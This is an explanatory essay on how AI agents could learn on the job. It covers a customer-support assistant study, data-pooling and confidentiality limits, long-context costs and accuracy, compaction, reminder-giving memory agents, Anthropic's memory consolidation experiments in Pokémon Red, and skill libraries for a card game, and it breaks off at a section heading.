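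An outside firm built an AI assistant by training GPT-3 further on past chats. The training data recorded each chat's outcome, including whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. The firm gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies during live chats and linked to internal technical documents. Workers could use a suggestion, change it or ignore it.

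The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It had only two trainers, so workers in the same team got access at different times. The researchers used these differences to estimate the effect:

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of problems that worker i solved per hour in month t. The term δ accounts for differences between months, such as tax season, α for lasting differences between workers, and X for time in the job. AI is zero before the worker has access to the assistant and one afterward, so β is the assistant's effect. The term ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

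The estimate for β was 0.30 extra problems solved per hour, a rise of 15%. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the result, but the researchers found similar effects on speed when they instead used the date each worker's team started.

The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret this as a transfer of good practice from the best workers, who had little to learn from their own methods.

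The study also gives a rare measurement of how long human newcomers take to become productive. Without the assistant, new workers solved about 1.8 problems per hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, even though the work was fairly uniform and they received weekly coaching. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 in two months. The average may rise partly because weaker workers quit, since about 60% of contact centre workers leave each year by industry estimates. Lawyers and auditors probably take longer to become productive, because their cases are fewer and more varied.

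Some of the knowledge that the assistant passed on wasn't tacit. Its links to documents helped workers find information that was already written down, and a phrase like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" could go in a manual. But the assistant also seems to have taught workers something they could use without it. When it broke down, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was clear among workers who had followed its suggestions closely and absent among those who had often ignored them.

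A later experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), had a more mixed result. AI help improved how workers dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers. At both companies, people remained responsible for the conversation, so neither study shows that the model could have done the job alone.

### Few long cases instead of many short chats

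Customer support suits this kind of learning unusually well. The study covers 3 million chats. Half of the conversations are about either payroll and taxes or account access, and 16 topics make up over 90%. The chat text contains almost everything that matters, and the company soon knows whether the problem is solved. Even there, the assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

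By comparison, a law firm with a hundred lawyers who each finish ten cases a year would need 3,000 years to accumulate 3 million cases. Legal cases differ from one another far more than password reset requests do. Lawyers also do much of their work in meetings and phone calls.

Counting cases understates how much data the firm has. A single lawsuit produces hundreds of letters and drafts, and each time a partner edits a draft, the firm gains an example of a mistake and its correction. An agent could learn a good deal about drafting from these, but much less about when to settle, a decision that comes up perhaps once per case.

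The supply of good examples may also shrink as people rely on the model. In the support study, top workers followed the suggestions more often over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the assistant during the study, but they warn that later versions may be less able to solve new problems if the best workers contribute fewer original ideas.

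### Why companies cannot easily pool their data

If one law firm has too few cases, several firms could in principle combine theirs. As calculated earlier, it can take 770 cases to detect that one method is modestly better than another. A firm with 40 comparable cases a year would need about 19 years to collect that many, but twenty such firms together would need less than a year.

Confidentiality limits what agents can share, even within a single firm. Suppose two of the firm's clients want to buy the same building, and an agent has noted that one will pay up to $9 million. If the agent uses this note while advising the other client, the firm has breached the first client's confidentiality. Law firms handle such conflicts among people by keeping the two teams and their files apart. A memory shared by all agents would undo this separation unless the firm divided it in the same way.

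It can be hard to remove confidential details from a lesson and keep it useful. "This buyer always raises its offer after a second refusal" is useless unless the buyer is identified, but identifying the buyer reveals how it negotiates. Ekelhart and colleagues describe the same dilemma for agents' memories, where removing names and figures may destroy the lesson, while keeping the lesson may leak the circumstances behind it. They add that companies often lack the records needed to sort the material. If nobody recorded each document's source and confidentiality, the same searchable store can hold both public reference works and secret client reports.

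Contracts may add further limits. If a customer bars its AI provider from training on its data, the provider cannot use that customer's cases to improve a shared model, though the customer's own agent may still keep notes on them. Limits on how long a provider may keep data are a problem when results come late. If the provider has to delete its records after 30 days and the judgment arrives after two years, it can no longer trace the judgment to the agent's actions.

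Training also makes information harder to remove. In an example from Ekelhart and colleagues, a support worker replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with one that grants an exception to a customer in hardship. The company stores both versions, uses them to train an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to the model) and builds the adapter into the next assistant. Deleting the original chat then doesn't change the weights. The company can delete the whole adapter, but not one person's contribution to it. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to verify that they worked.

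A provider could avoid mixing customers' information by training separate weights for each customer. Each set of weights would learn from only one customer's cases, so a firm with 40 cases a year would again have to wait 19 years.

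## What a long context window can and cannot carry

A firm that can't retrain a model for itself might still have an agent that learns, if the context window were big enough. If the window held the tax agent's entire history from January to June, including every return, client email and comment from the partner, the agent could draw on all of it when preparing the next return. In-context learning might then make weight updates unnecessary. Without them, there would be no risk of catastrophic forgetting, and no client's data would end up in weights that other customers share.

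*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, adapts this argument to today's context windows. After each task, the agent writes short notes that stay in the window permanently and longer documentation that it can look up in files. In the essay's invented example, the model has a window of 1 million tokens, needs half of it for the current task and adds 1,000 tokens of notes per task. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half after 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can compress the notes and carry on. The essay adds that people need long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, and might manage without it if their working memory never filled up.

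Models can learn from very long contexts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. In one test, the model saw a long list of labelled examples and had to label a new item. Averaged over all lengths, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.3 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 98.0.

### How much fits, and at what price

By autumn 2026, a context window of about 1 million tokens was standard for leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A few models have larger windows. LLM Gateway's *long context*, a vendor's page, lists Grok 4.1 Fast at 2 million tokens. Meta advertises 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central's *The million token models* reports that Scout's recall gets worse beyond 1 million.

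The price of filling a long context window varies widely between models. In *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*, Morph calculated in June that filling a million-token window a single time cost $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $10 with Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra also cost $10 per million input tokens in September, according to *Context window and pricing comparison*. Some companies charge extra for long inputs. Willison (2026) noted in March that the surcharge began at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 272,000 for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic had none for its newest models.

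If we assume that an agent processes 2 million tokens a day by constantly opening files and reading the results of its actions, its history after 125 working days is 250 million tokens, more than Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood. A million-token window would hold half a day of this history, and Llama 4 Scout's would hold one working week. At $10 per million tokens, reading the whole history once would cost $2,500, and the agent would need it again for its next step. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, but they have to store the results of that processing.

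### Attention and the key-value cache

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In each layer of the network, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key describes what information a token offers, and the value contains that information. The model compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each earlier token j and turns the results into weights:

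wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of each list. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. If the agent is about to enter an estimate in a tax return, the partner's comment about sources should get a high weight.

The model has to compare every token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in each layer. Doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. The agent's six-month history would take 62,500 times as many comparisons as a text of 1 million tokens.

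The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the provider stores them instead of recalculating them. This store is the key-value cache. Its size per token is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. The heads are separate sets of keys and values that work in parallel, and the head size is d. A large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs

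2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB for each token. A million tokens take up 328 GB, and the six-month history takes up about 82 TB. Each agent with a different history needs its own cache, and the model has to read from it for every token it writes, so the cache normally sits in the scarce, fast memory attached to the chips.

### Making the cache smaller

Developers have greatly reduced these requirements. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model whose layers alternate between two attention methods. Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, then uses only the entries that a quick scoring step rates as most relevant. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry but uses all the entries. Both methods keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.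 DeepSeek says the resulting cache is about 2% of the size needed by a common design with the same heads, head size and number format as in the calculation here. At that ratio, the 82 TB cache would shrink to about 1.6 TB.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that reduces memory use further by sharing the same keys and values across several layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers. Its main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, so 250 million tokens would need 0.22 TB. The computation for each new token also rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 to 1 million tokens.

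In return, the model uses very little of the text directly. Each new token draws on 512 selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens. In a million-token text, 512 entries are at most about 0.1% of the total. The model makes a fresh selection in eight of its 40 layers, so an entry that misses one selection may get into another. But if the partner's comment ranks 600th in all eight selections, it has no direct effect on the token the model is writing. DeepSeek reports that the new model performs better than its predecessor despite the smaller cache. But the new model is also bigger and was trained on more data, so this doesn't show how much the compression reduces accuracy.

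Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model adds each token's key and value to a running total:

S = Σⱼ kⱼvⱼᵀ

Linear attention stores keys and values together in a fixed-size matrix, S, and multiplies the current query by S to get the output. With a head size of 128, S contains 16,384 numbers, the same amount of data as the keys and values of 64 tokens, whether the text has a thousand tokens or 250 million. As a result, stored items interfere with each other. At most 128 keys of this size can be orthogonal to one another, and beyond that number a query for one item also brings back parts of others. Newer versions fade or overwrite old items, which discards information before anyone knows whether it will matter.

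Hybrid models combine linear layers with some full-attention layers, so exact recall remains possible. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) has one full-attention layer for every three linear ones, which shrinks the cache by about three quarters. Test-time training instead stores the text in some of the model's weights.

A six-month context would need a cache of 0.22 TB, so storage no longer rules it out. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supports at most 1 million tokens, and a small cache doesn't mean the model would work well at 250 times that length. DeepSeek guarantees to keep a cache for only 72 hours, so a client's agent that returned after a month would probably have to process the old text again.

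### The usable part of the window

A model may accept a million tokens without using them well. The simplest test requires the model to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text, which it can often do by matching words. Harder tests require it to tell similar items apart or combine several facts.

Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports results on two harder tests at 1 million tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on finding a particular item among several similar ones, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.4% on following links through a large network. Anthropic presents these as the best results at that length, but both models still made many errors on text that fit inside the window.

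Huang and colleagues also found that models lose different abilities at different rates. The table shows average scores for two maximum text lengths.

| Model and task | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, telling similar items apart | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.2, finding passages that answer a question | 74.9 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, telling similar items apart | 85.0 | 49.7 |

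These two models were among those that did almost perfectly at learning from labelled examples. An agent might therefore learn a house style from hundreds of past returns and still confuse one client's year-end with another's. Across all abilities, the models' overall scores fell by 24.3% on average when the limit rose from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only 8.5%. When a text was too long for a model's window, Huang and colleagues removed the middle, so part of the average fall comes from some models receiving incomplete texts.

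The good result for labelled examples may not extend to other kinds of learning. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from the context and apply it, which is closer to what an accountant does with a new client. Every model did worse as the context grew. Models did better when they reasoned more before answering, especially with long contexts.

Length is only part of the difficulty. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured three other properties in 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scope is the share of the text that the model needs for its answer. Depth is the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another. Dispersion describes how widely the relevant passages are scattered:

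dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

L is the length of the text, S the total length of the relevant passages, and H the distance from the start of the first passage to the end of the last. Suppose a history of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant comments of 500 tokens each, one starting at token 10,000 and the other at token 90,000. The dispersion is 79,500 / 99,000, or about 0.8. If the comments were next to each other, it would be zero.

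The four models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tended to do worse on questions with higher values of each property. Doubling the depth lowered scores about as much as doubling the length. Longer texts also lowered scores more when the evidence was scattered. For the same kind of task, going from a fairly short text to a fairly long one lowered the predicted score by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely scattered and by 1.1 points when it was close together. These differences are modest individually, but questions that were moderately hard in all three ways scored 5.4 points below average.

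This matters for on-the-job learning because the most valuable lessons tend to be scattered. An agent can find a client's year-end in one email, but to realise that the client has become evasive since March, it has to compare many emails over several months. The second task has greater scope, dispersion and depth.

The position of evidence can matter too, even in short texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 with texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and found that both models used evidence in the middle least.

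For agents, the text also grows as they work. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%, but accuracy fell quickly as the description of the agent's surroundings got longer. Newer models may do better, since Opus 4.6 declined much less than most others in the tests by Huang and colleagues, but all of these tests used far fewer than 250 million tokens.

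### Training on shorter texts

One likely reason for these losses is that models train mostly on shorter texts than they later have to handle. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, and only then extended them to 1 million. Leaving long sequences until late makes sense because they take more compute, but it creates the mismatch between training and use that Amodei mentioned to Patel.

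Part of the problem is that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are, and a model is trained only on distances up to a certain length. Developers can rescale positions so that longer distances fall within that range, and then train the model a little more. This helps the model process longer text but doesn't train it to identify which facts from three months ago matter today.

Long training sequences don't necessarily teach this either. Developers pack several documents into one sequence to avoid wasting space, and DeepSeek prevents attention from crossing between them. A million-token sequence can therefore consist of many short documents with no long-distance connections. DeepSeek does say a substantial share of its training used very long sequences. The ideal material would be complete records of months of professional work, but these are rare and usually private.

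### What compaction loses

When the history no longer fits in the context window, the harness has to drop some of it. In compaction, the model summarizes its work so far, and the harness replaces the old history with the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that writing this summary takes essentially the same skill as writing notes for a future session, since in both cases the model has to predict what a reader without the full history will need.

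Even good summaries can lose important details if an agent compacts its context often. If each summary keeps a given detail with probability p, independently of the other summaries, the detail survives n summaries with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.95, the detail has a 4.6% chance of surviving 60 summaries. An agent that processes 2 million tokens each working day in a million-token window has to compact about twice a day, so it would reach 60 summaries in six weeks and 250 in six months.

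| Chance that one summary keeps the detail | Survives 60 summaries | Survives 250 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.6% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 55% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 78% |

If better selection raises a detail's chance of surviving each summary to 99.9%, the detail will probably last the whole six months. Real summaries also keep some details more reliably than others. A client's name appears in every summary because the agent keeps using it, and the harness can copy fixed instructions word for word instead of relying on a summary. The details most at risk are those that seem unimportant for a long time. For example, the agent may drop a $400 discrepancy in February because it looks trivial, then need it in June.

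Keeping the original history in a searchable log changes the calculation. If the agent finds a missing detail in the log with probability r, its chance of having the detail when needed becomes

P = pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ) × r

With r at 70%, the chance after 60 summaries rises from 4.6% to 71%, and it barely falls after that, because the log doesn't degrade with each summary. But the agent has to realise that it should search. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, agents often failed to notice that they lacked necessary information, which suggests that r could be low for details the agent doesn't know it has lost.

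Recursive language models extend the log idea. According to a comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the harness keeps the whole input outside the window, and the model writes small programs to search it and calls copies of itself to read sections. This reportedly improved results even for inputs that would have fitted in the window, but with GPT-5 it took several times as long.

An agent sometimes does better with its full history than with retrieved pieces of it. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), agents had to solve puzzles in which every earlier clue limited the possible answers. Models with the full history usually beat versions with added memory systems, because missing a single clue could make the reasoning fail. Similarly, an agent preparing a tax return may assign the tax to the wrong person if it retrieves the record of a building's sale but not an earlier agreement about who owned it.

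### Clearing old results

Context editing is a simpler alternative to summarising. As the window fills, the harness deletes old tool calls and their results, such as the contents of files the agent opened hours ago, and leaves the conversation in place. Anthropic introduced context editing in September 2025, along with a tool for keeping notes in files.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29% on its own and by 39% when combined with the notes. In a separate test with 100 rounds of web searches, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have run out of context. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and it doesn't give the underlying scores, so a 29% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 77%.

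The method works best for material that the agent can fetch again. Deleting the text of a tax form is harmless if the form is still on disk. But if the deleted text was a client's live account balance, fetching it again may return a different number, and the agent will no longer have the one it based its decision on.

### Information that stops guiding the agent

An agent may not act on a detail even when it is still in the window. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) calls this behavioral state decay. The paper describes agents that note a requirement early on and later break it while fixing something else, or that see a command fail and then try almost the same command again. The information may have dropped out of the context, or it may still be there but not affect the next decision.

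Their solution is a second agent that watches the first and gives it reminders. This memory agent keeps a memory bank with three parts: private notes on progress, facts and requirements, and a record of what the first agent has tried and what happened. At every step in the main experiments, it reads the task, the last eight messages and the bank, then adds or deletes entries. It then decides whether to insert a short reminder into the first agent's context.

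In one test, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on this claim. When the memory agent was running, it reminded the other agent to rely on the verified records.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested it on 85 command-line tasks and 278 customer service conversations.

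| Agent doing the work | Tasks | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Command line | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Command line | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Customer service | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Customer service | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The gains were larger for Sonnet, the weaker model, which was watched by a stronger one. When one copy of Opus watched another, the watched copy solved only two more of the 85 command-line tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

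The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for Sonnet in customer service. The full system scored slightly lower in this comparison than in the main results.

| Help that Sonnet received | Success over all tasks | Average of the three industries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Memory bank, reminders only when useful | 61.2% | 64.3% |
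| Memory bank, a reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a memory bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Records found by Mem0, a separate memory product | 60.8% | 62.1% |

Wu and colleagues highlight the average across the three industries, where the full system did best, but over all tasks, reminders without a memory bank did almost as well. The results therefore support timely reminders from a capable model more strongly than they support the memory bank. They also fit the idea of behavioral state decay, since showing the agent the entire bank at every step helped less than selecting what mattered. But a second model can also help by spotting new mistakes, so some of the gains may not come from restoring forgotten information.

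Because running a leading model at every step is expensive, the researchers tried Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, as the memory agent for a larger Qwen model. Before the smaller model received special training, its reminders slightly lowered the larger model's score on a set of 85 command-line tasks. After training, they raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks. Each of these tests covered a single task or conversation, so they show whether an agent can keep track of a requirement until the job is done, but not whether it would still follow the partner's January comment in June.

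## How agents write, find and correct external memory

A second model can remind an agent of a requirement until the job ends. To follow the partner's January comment in June, the tax agent also needs external memory and a way to find the right note.

### From a comment to a note and back

Suppose the partner sends back a return in January and asks, "Where does the $12,000 for kitchen repairs come from?" The agent has to decide whether to record anything from this comment. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports Anthropic's view that memory is a prediction about the future, since recording a rule implies that it will be needed again. If the agent treats the comment as a question about one invoice, it will find the invoice, answer the partner and record nothing.

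If the agent does write a note, the wording affects how widely it applies. "Kitchen repairs need an invoice" is accurate but almost useless for other clients, while "This partner wants a source document behind every estimate" would also help with the dentist.

The agent must then choose where to save the note. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store in which every memory has a path, like a file in a folder. If the agent files the note under the restaurant group, it may never open that folder while working on the dentist's return.

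An agent can retrieve notes by path, by matching words or by vector search. For vector search, a separate model turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness does the same with the agent's query and returns the passages that score highest on a measure such as

similarity(q, m) = q·m / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and m the embedding of a stored passage. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A query about depreciation on dental equipment may score low against a note about sources for estimates, and the search then misses that note even though it applies.

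Retrieved notes take up limited space in the context window, so Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends loading only what is currently relevant. Any such limit can exclude a note the agent needs. For example, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines of the index, so it would not load a pointer on line 230.

Even with the note in its context, the agent may hand in an unsourced estimate. Wu and colleagues call this kind of lapse behavioral state decay. Someone also has to revise or delete the note when it stops being true. If the partner retires in May and her successor wants short files without attachments, the old note will make the agent's work worse.

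A lesson helps an agent only if six steps all succeed, from deciding to record it to acting on it. If each step independently works 95% of the time, all six succeed 74% of the time.

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the agent failed to write, find or use the information it needed. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) locate the fault by replacing parts of the memory with perfect substitutes and asking the same questions again. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly by itself, 65% with a perfect search of its own notes, and 90% with the relevant passages from the original history. Retrieval then accounts for 15 points of the loss and writing for 25. The agent loses the last 10 points by failing to use information in its context. Zhu and colleagues treat these gaps as a guide to what needs repair and don't claim that every failure has a single cause.

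### The main designs

Developers can store an agent's experience in several ways, and many products combine them. According to IT之家, Anthropic distinguishes session logs, notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and text the harness inserts into the context.

| Design | What it stores | How the agent finds it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | The full record of each session | Text search, or reading from the start | The relevant line is among millions of others |
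| Notes in files | Short statements that the agent writes | File names, or an index the harness loads | The agent never wrote the note, or wrote it wrongly |
| Vector search | Passages and their embeddings | Similarity to the query | The closest match is out of date |
| Case library | Past tasks with their actions and results | Similarity to the new task | Two cases look alike but need different treatment |
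| Skill library | Procedures or programs | A trigger, or a description of the skill | The agent uses a skill where it doesn't fit |
| Linked wiki | Pages on clients, people and topics | Links between pages, or search | One wrong page misleads readers of every page that relies on it |

Raw logs lose the least information. They preserve the exact words of the partner's comment, including details that nobody thought important in January, but the agent has to interpret them again each time it reads them. Notes and wikis record an interpretation in advance but leave out some of the evidence. A sensible store therefore keeps both and links each note to the part of the log that supports it.

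A case library lets an agent reuse judgements it can't put into a rule. The tax agent could store 200 past discrepancies with the cause of each, and look up the most similar ones when a new discrepancy appears. This works only if the stored descriptions include the details that distinguish one cause from another. Two $400 discrepancies can have identical descriptions even though one client was treating an employee as a contractor and the other had mistyped a date.

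Skill libraries store ways of doing things. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes reusable code as the fastest path from experience to capability. Its main example is Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote in a growing library. One advantage of code is that a developer can test it. The tax agent could save a script that flags any mileage log in which most trips are round numbers, and run it on last year's logs to see how often it raises a false alarm. A script like this can capture one of the accountant's warning signs only after somebody has noticed the pattern.

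### What two models wrote down in Pokémon Red

In *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, Anthropic compared how two of its models took notes while playing Pokémon Red, a video game in which players explore a world and win badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model could write whatever it liked in a folder and read it later.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives the results after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, the older model, had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge. It often opened a new file for each battle, object and character. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges.

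Sonnet's notes went out of date as the game moved on, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point, it did nothing but create and delete files for 17 steps. Anthropic attributes Fable's advantage to recording only what the game didn't show. Fable could read its money and position off the screen at any time, but without notes it would have lost the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out.

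The same advice applies to the tax agent. It has no reason to copy the client's address out of the tax software, where someone will keep it current, but it should note that the client answers emails only on Mondays, because no system will record that.

However, this comparison is weak evidence. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that it rests on one game per model. Fable is also more than a year newer than Sonnet and is probably better at reading the screen and planning a route, so it might have won more badges without notes. The quality of play could also have affected the notes, since a player that keeps getting stuck has more failures to write about. To isolate the effect of the notes, Anthropic would have to run the same model many times with different note-taking instructions.

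Qubit describes one experiment that comes closer to this. The more advanced Claude models did better when the researchers told them they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to record. Detailed note-taking rules may therefore hold back a capable model, though a weaker one might need them.

### Correcting notes between sessions

A wrong note can do more damage than a missing one. Later in Pokémon Red, the player has to cross Mt. Moon from west to east through a cave. A building where players heal their Pokémon stands near the western entrance. Claude noted that the building was on the eastern side, so each time it left, it acted as though it had already crossed. Qubit reports that Claude stepped off the same one-way ledge three times, landed back on the road it had come from, and finally walked to the previous town. It never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the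 mountain.

Anthropic then ran a consolidation session, in which a model reviews stored records between sessions to correct, merge and reorganise them, on the same folder of notes. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming". The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, it went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

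The two runs started from the same notes apart from the correction, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one between Sonnet and Fable. But there was only one run of each kind, so luck in the cave could account for part of the difference. The mistake was also easy to confirm because the log contained the evidence against it. The tax agent could use its log to discover that it had copied a year-end wrongly from a client's email, but not that the client had given the wrong date or that the partner had approved a bad return.

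Anthropic offers dreaming to developers as a background job. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a job reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the old one intact. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers decide how often dreaming runs and whether to check the changes before they take effect. The service also keeps every earlier version of a memory, so a developer can undo a bad edit.

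The tax agent would go through several hundred sessions in six months, so no single job could compare all of them under the 100-session limit. If the January job drops the remark about a $400 discrepancy, the June job won't have it unless someone includes the January session again.

Consolidation also costs money because it uses paid computation, so an agent can't recheck every note every night. Qubit reports that Anthropic advises checking notes most often if they go out of date easily or the agent uses them a lot. Notes the harness loads at the start of every task need particular care, because a mistake in one affects all the work that follows.

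### A wiki built from 350,000 documents

Consolidation can also build new reference material. Anthropic tried this on roughly 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May 2026. The documents held about 420 million tokens, enough to fill 420 context windows of a million tokens each. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 read them and wrote a wiki of linked pages over up to 128 sessions.

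The researchers then asked 25 questions and measured what share of the grading criteria the answers met. With the wiki alone, the share rose from 13% after 2 sessions to 48% after 128. Qubit reports that search alone reached 53% and the two together 61%, with a saving of about 20,000 tokens per question. (IT之家 gives 54% for search alone.)

The rise from 13% to 48% is more striking than the wiki's contribution to ordinary search, but probably less important. After two sessions, the agents can have read only a small part of the 420 million tokens, so much of the improvement may come from reading more documents, and less from organising them better. Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than ordinary search. Adding it to search raised the score by 7 or 8 points, which is about two questions out of 25 if every question counts equally.

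Consolidation did better in a test on documents from company mergers. According to РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*, the model was 87% accurate when it used the knowledge base it had built and 73% accurate when it used plain search. Merger documents may suit a knowledge base because they all concern the same few companies and refer to one another, but the difference between the two tests could have other causes.

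Both tests measured how well agents organise documents that other people wrote. That skill would help the tax agent in its first week, when it has to find its way around years of client files. Neither test measured whether the agent can learn the right lesson from its own rejected returns.

### A skill library for a card game

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested notes about how to act. Their agent played Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards, chooses a route and fights a series of battles with random card draws. A playthrough typically takes about 80 minutes and involves hundreds of decisions. The game's developer says people win 16% of playthroughs at the lowest difficulty.

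The harness writes a new prompt for each major decision and leaves out the transcript of earlier decisions. The prompt has five layers: fixed instructions, the legal moves, the relevant game rules, summaries of past games, and skills. A skill is strategic advice with a trigger, so advice about a particular kind of enemy appears only when the agent faces that kind of enemy. The researchers could switch off the summaries and the skills separately, and they ran ten games with Gemini 3.1 Pro under each condition.

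| What the agent had | Wins in 10 games | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no memory layers | 3 | 11–60% |
| Full prompt, no memory layers | 4 | 17–69% |
| Full prompt and skills written by people | 6 | 31–83% |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 | 31–83% |
| Full prompt, skills and summaries of past games | 6 | 31–83% |

Ten games per condition are far too few to establish that six wins against three reflects a real doubling. Cheng and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.37 and call the result directional. If the agent's true chance of winning were 45% with or without skills, two sets of ten games would still differ by three or more wins about 26% of the time. The researchers would need about 40 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

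The comparison between three and six wins also doesn't isolate the effect of the skills, because the agent had a reduced prompt when it won three games. With the full prompt, it won four games without skills and six with them. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 95 games per condition. Summaries of past games added no wins.

The agent also did not learn these skills on the job. People wrote one set and designed the templates for the other, and the harness saved nothing new during the test games. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can use good advice it is given.

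In other runs, the agent could update its memory after each game, which is closer to on-the-job learning. The harness compared lost battles with the usual result against the same enemy, had a model draft a new skill, and tested the draft. It kept a skill only if it helped in at least two of three trials and did no harm in any, and further checks removed duplicates. Most drafts failed or became part of an existing skill. Agents with this memory reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those without it stopped at levels 2 to 4. However, the agent moved up after a win and tried again after a loss, so the highest level it reached also depends on how many games it played.

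Skills may not transfer well from one model to another. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models memory built around Gemini's play, and each played five games with it. Qwen's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, DeepSeek's fell from 41.3 to 33.8, and neither won a game. Five games per model is a small sample, but a firm that changes its model should at least check whether the old notes still help.

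The researchers decided against retrieving raw logs by similarity. Two situations in the game can look almost the same but require opposite moves, depending on the order of the cards or an object the player picked up an hour earlier. The same is true of the accountant's discrepancies.

### When notes go out of date

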